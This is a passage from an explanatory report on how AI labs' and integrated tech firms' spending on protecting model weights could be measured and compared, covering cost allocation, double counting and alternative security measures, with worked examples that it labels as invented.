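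Amodei's June 2024 figure of 8% of employees is the closest that either lab has come to publishing the size of its security team. He didn't define security, so it is unclear whether the 8% includes employees who look for ways to make models break the company's usage rules, as the outside testers he described in the same talk do. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Eight percent of that would be about 420 people, but there is little reason to assume that the share held, because the number of employees grew by about 170% in the last year alone.

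The most recent figure comes from Anthropic, which reports moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. The company stopped most work on new features, and researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Teams could return to their normal jobs only after meeting strict criteria, and most had done so by early summer.

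The 150 engineers were at least 3% of the company, though some worked on keeping services running rather than preventing theft. To protect the weights directly, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that contain them, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic probably gave up the most by delaying features and research, which no accounts would show as security spending.

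OpenAI has published even less. Its $1 million grant programme funded outsiders' defensive projects, not the protection of its own weights. In October 2023 it said it was "continuing to invest" in cybersecurity and protection against insiders, but gave no amount.

### Do the labs spend too little?

Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency before she became a White House adviser, told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that the labs needed to invest more in cybersecurity, according to Gupta. Her criticism implies that the labs spend too little on preventing theft, given the dangers they describe. In the published accounts of the interview, she does not name a sum or say what the labs now spend, so her view is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

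Anthropic's finances partly support her view. At the end of September it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, so it could afford a much larger security budget. Anthropic also wrote that it started the April effort because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, in effect admitting that its earlier efforts had not kept up.

Money may not be the labs' main constraint. Clinton complained in 2023 that qualified security engineers were scarce and that AI security experts did not exist yet, so he looked for good engineers who could learn quickly. Stronger protection also slows research, so a lab could double its security budget and still be poorly protected if it refused to accept the delay.

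Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in securing its weights but gave no amount, so its reply doesn't settle the matter either. The Free Press Journal (2026) also carried this reply but included no response from OpenAI.

### The numbers that are missing

No public figure is known for any of these:

- what Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle or any other host spends on protecting the data centres that hold the labs' weights
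- how much of the price of rented computing pays for the provider's security
- what discounts OpenAI and Anthropic receive
- who pays for extra protection at sites built for one lab
- what either lab spends on its own security, in total or on weights
- how many people at either lab now work on security

Stock market listings may not fill these gaps. American rules require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, but not how much they spend on cybersecurity. Anthropic will have to follow these rules once it is listed, and OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already follow them, but their annual reports do not give the cost of protecting their data centres.

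## How can security spending be compared between a standalone lab and an integrated firm?

Even if every company published its security budget, the figures would not be directly comparable. A standalone lab's budget leaves out the security it buys through its cloud bill. An integrated firm's AI unit has a similar gap in its budget, because another department supplies the guards and network security. The firm's company-wide budget includes those costs, but it also covers protecting email, maps, advertising and everything else the firm runs.

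### Three measures

Unit spending is what the AI developer itself spends on security. For a standalone lab this is its whole security budget, and for an integrated firm it is the budget of the AI unit, such as Google DeepMind. The company total is what the entire company spends, which for a standalone lab is the same figure. Allocated spending adds to unit spending an estimate of what it costs to secure the infrastructure that the models run on:

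Lab: allocated spending = own spending + (cloud bill × provider's security share)

Integrated firm: allocated spending = AI unit's spending + (shared security budget × share attributed to AI)

The provider's security share is the fraction of a cloud bill that pays for the provider's security work. This share probably differs between providers, so a lab that uses several should multiply each bill by that provider's share and add up the results. If the lab counts separate charges, such as fees for encryption keys, as its own security spending, it should subtract them from the bill before multiplying.

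The share also has to be a share of the price, not of the provider's costs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that Google Cloud had $58.7 billion in revenue in 2025 and cost $44.8 billion to run. If security had made up 2% of those costs, it would have been about 1.5% of what customers paid. Applying the 2% to a $20 billion bill would therefore give an estimate of $400 million instead of about $305 million.

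The lab's formula leaves out the cost of securing copies of the weights in managed model services, which providers pay for out of the fees they keep. A full estimate would add a share of those fees.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab spends $200 million on its own security and has a $20 billion cloud bill, of which 1% to 3% pays for the providers' security. An integrated firm's AI unit spends $100 million on security. The firm also has a separate shared security budget of $5 billion, and it could attribute 10% to 30% of that to AI.

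| Measure | Lab | Integrated firm | Who spends more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit spending | $200 million | $100 million | Lab, by 2 to 1 |
| Company total | $200 million | $5.1 billion | Firm, by about 25 to 1 |
| Allocated spending | $400 million to $800 million | $600 million to $1.6 billion | Depends on the two shares |

Each company could truthfully claim to be far ahead by choosing the measure that suits it. Allocated spending is the fairest of the three measures because it is meant to count the same kinds of work at both companies, but the two companies' ranges overlap, so it doesn't show which is ahead.

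The comparison depends on two assumptions, the provider's security share (*p*) and the share of the firm's shared budget attributed to AI (*a*). In millions of dollars, the two companies' totals are equal when 200 + 20,000*p* = 100 + 5,000*a*, or *a* = 2% + 4*p*. The lab's total is higher when *a* is below that value. If the provider's share is 1%, the lab's total is higher only when the firm attributes less than 6% of its shared budget to AI, which is outside the assumed range. If the provider's share is 3%, the threshold rises to 14%.

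The firm therefore leads under most of the assumptions. If every combination within the two ranges were equally likely, the lab would lead in only one case in 20. But nobody outside the companies knows the real ranges, and if a provider's share were 5%, the lab would lead whenever the firm attributed less than 22% to AI.

### Why no allocation is uniquely right

An integrated firm's guards, login system and security specialists are paid for from a shared budget and protect its search engine, email and AI models. The firm would still need nearly all of them if it closed its AI unit, so nobody can say how much of their cost to attribute to AI.

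Regulators have met the same problem in setting prices for utilities and for railways, where one track carries many kinds of freight. Braeutigam (1979), in *An Analysis of Fully Distributed Cost Pricing in Regulated Industries*, compared three rules that regulators had used to divide shared costs among services. The rules divided them in proportion to each service's output, the costs clearly due to it, or its revenue. Since nobody can trace a shared cost to a single product, he wrote, any rule for dividing it "will be arbitrary".

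Alphabet's accounts show roughly how much the choice of allocation method matters. The company charges its divisions for central costs such as data centres "generally based on usage, headcount, or revenue". If it divided a hypothetical $5 billion security budget between its two main divisions, Google Services and Google Cloud, the 2025 figures imply that Google Cloud would bear about 15% by revenue ($730 million), 18% by total costs ($900 million) or 33% by employee pay ($1.6 billion). The cost and pay percentages are partly circular, because the figures behind them already include central expenses that Alphabet has allocated.

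Outsiders can't repeat this calculation for AI because Alphabet doesn't report AI as a separate division. It reports some of the cost of developing its general AI models outside its divisions, in a category that also includes philanthropy, legal costs and fines. The cost of running AI features in Search is presumably counted under Google Services.

Suppose AI uses 30% of the electricity in the invented firm's data centres, employs 10% of its staff and brings in 5% of its revenue. Allocating the shared budget by electricity use puts AI's security spending at $1.6 billion. Allocating it by staff gives $600 million, and by revenue $350 million, which is less than the lowest estimate for the lab. Revenue is an especially poor guide for AI, because a model built into a search engine may have no revenue attributed to it.

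Some ways of dividing a shared cost can still be ruled out. IIASA's *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a guide from a research institute in Austria, uses the example of three cities that need water. They could build separate waterworks for $6.5 million, $4.2 million and $1.5 million, or a joint one for $10.6 million, which would save $1.6 million. Dividing the joint cost by population would charge the largest city $7.1 million, more than it would pay alone. The guide therefore limits each city's share to no more than it would pay alone and no less than the extra cost of including it. For the largest city, that means between $5.3 million and $6.5 million. Two more elaborate methods give about $6.0 million, but IIASA still warns that there is no "correct answer to cost allocation".

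By the same limits, AI's share of security spending should be at least what the firm would save without AI, and at most what the AI unit would pay to protect itself alone. If the invented firm would save $400 million without AI, and the unit would have to spend $1.5 billion to replace the shared protection, AI's share should be between 8% and 30%. That range excludes the 5% from the revenue rule, but its upper limit is still almost four times its lower one. Only the firm could estimate these amounts, and others could check them only if it published its reasoning.

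### Counting the same guard twice

Google guards the machines it rents to Anthropic, so the guards' wages are part of Google's shared budget and are also built into Anthropic's cloud bill.

Suppose the invented firm hosts the invented lab and receives $8 billion of the lab's $20 billion cloud bill, and 2% of the bill is spent on security. The firm's budget and the lab's allocated spending then both include the same $160 million. Adding the firm's total of $5.1 billion to the lab's $600 million gives $5.7 billion, which counts that $160 million twice. The two companies and the lab's other hosts spent $5.54 billion on this security.

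That error is small, but double counting can also change the comparison. Suppose the firm attributes 30% of its shared budget to AI because AI accelerators use 30% of its electricity, and outside labs rent a third of those accelerators. Only 20% of the budget belongs to the firm's own AI, so its allocated spending falls from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion. The other $500 million protects other companies' models, including those of the lab in the comparison. The firm can avoid this error by subtracting what it spends on protecting outside customers' machines before it attributes any of the rest to its own AI.

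Rentals between cloud providers make double counting of security spending worse. When Microsoft rents capacity from another cloud company and a lab uses it, a data center guard's wage can appear in that company's budget, in Microsoft's costs and in the lab's bill.

A guard at a shared site protects both Gemini and Claude, so a study of how much protection each model has could reasonably count the guard's full wage for both. Adding those figures together would overstate what the companies spent, because it would count the same wage twice.

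### What to divide by

Bigger companies usually spend more on security, so a comparison may divide security spending by some measure of company size. The next table uses the midpoints of the ranges in the invented example, $600 million for the lab and $1.1 billion for the firm. The company sizes are also invented, though the firm's revenue is close to Alphabet's 2025 revenue of $403 billion.

| Security spending as a share of | Lab | Integrated firm | Whose share is higher? |
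|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.5% of $40 billion | 0.3% of $400 billion | Lab, by more than 5 to 1 |
| AI research spending | 2.4% of $25 billion | 3.7% of $30 billion | Firm |
| AI computing | 3.0% of $20 billion | 2.8% of $40 billion | Lab, barely |

Dividing security spending by revenue favours the lab because the integrated firm's spending figure covers only AI security, while its revenue comes from the whole company. At Alphabet, 85% of revenue comes from Google Services, which is mostly advertising. A fair comparison would divide by AI revenue, but Alphabet's accounts don't report that separately.

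Research spending is a closer match, but companies may define it differently, and at Anthropic most of it is computing. Computing spending is probably the best of the three measures because it roughly tracks how many machines need protecting. However, the lab's figure includes its cloud providers' profit, while the integrated firm counts its own machines at cost, so the same machines look more expensive at the lab.

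The choice of denominator also affects how one company's spending appears to change over time. Tom's Hardware calculates that, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold and its research costs about fivefold. Its computing bill almost quadrupled. If Anthropic had quadrupled its security spending over the same period, that spending would have barely changed as a share of computing, but it would have fallen by about a fifth as a share of research and by more than 70% as a share of revenue.

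Ordinary companies show a milder version of this effect. The *2025 Security Budget Benchmark Summary Report* (2025), based on a survey of 587 chief information security officers by the security advisory firm IANS, found that security fell from 11.9% of IT spending in 2024 to 10.9% in 2025 but stayed flat as a share of revenue. IANS thought the fall was probably due to higher spending on AI and cloud infrastructure.

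The 10.9% figure would be a misleading yardstick for AI labs. The hypothetical lab's own security spending of $200 million is only 1% of its cloud bill, about a tenth of the share these companies spend. But a lab's bill consists largely of accelerators, and doubling their number at the same guarded site does not double the work of guarding it.

### Does spending measure protection?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, concludes that closing the gaps in weight security would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. A lab with almost no security budget is therefore unlikely to be well protected. Among labs with larger budgets, spending is a weak guide to security, partly because it doesn't reflect how much each lab has to protect. If the invented lab's $600 million covers 30 sites, the lab spends $20 million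 on each. A lab that kept its weights at three sites could spend the same on each with $60 million.

Some of the best protections barely show up in a security budget because their main drawback is that they slow research. High spending can also be a sign of past security failures, because companies often spend heavily after a break-in.

RAND's security levels allow a comparison of results instead of budgets. They apply in the same way to a standalone lab and an integrated firm, and they require no rule for dividing shared costs. But a rating is useful only if the assessor can see the systems and covers every host. The December ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic may not have met either condition.

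Published scores of companies' safety commitments are easier to check than their security spending. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, with a quotation and an explanation for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria cover the management of catastrophic risk in general, so protection against theft is only part of the total. Stelling and colleagues caution that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may not do what their documents describe. A high score is evidence of clear commitments, which are easier to hold a company to, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe.

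Simulated attacks by outsiders measure how well a company protects its weights more directly than spending does. In 2024 RAND listed them among the measures that labs should adopt first, and found that none of those measures was in wide use. To compare a standalone lab with an integrated firm, the same team would attack both with the same budget and deadline, then report how close it came to a decoy weights file and how long the staff took to notice. The team's size, budget and deadline could be based on RAND's description of the attackers at each security level.

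The test result would still apply only to that team on that occasion, and no consultancy can imitate a state operation with a thousand people. An integrated firm could also authorise the whole test itself, while a standalone lab would need its cloud providers' permission before anyone tested their systems.

Counting the places where weights are kept is simpler, but the count has to include inference sites. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, notes that inference tends to run on less uniform and less tightly controlled clusters than training does.

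*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how countries could verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty, proposes keeping a model's weights at the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, and letting another party verify the security there, including against insiders. The aim is to let outsiders monitor every use of the model, but both conditions would also make theft harder.

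The number of people who could copy the weights is just as useful, provided it includes the hosts' staff. A lab that counted only its own employees would look more secure than an integrated firm that counted its technicians, even if as many people could reach the lab's machines as the firm's. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as access, which Habryka and Karnofsky could not agree on in the dispute over Anthropic's promises.

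None of these counts is enough alone, since one badly guarded site can create a greater risk of theft than ten well-guarded ones. Combined with an outside test, they would be a better measure of that risk than any budget, and a company could publish them without identifying its buildings.

### What a published comparison must state

A spending comparison can still be useful if readers can see how its authors made it. It should state:

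- which companies and which year it covers, and whether each figure is unit spending, a company total or allocated spending
- what counts as security, and whether that includes security products for sale or only the company's own protection
- the cloud bill, the provider's security share and the evidence for that share
- the size of the shared budget, the rule for dividing it, and the result under at least one other rule
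- how much of the shared budget protects outside customers, and whether the authors removed it
- what the authors divided by, and whether it covers the same part of the company as the security figure
- the number of sites and people with access to the weights, the security level reached and who assessed it
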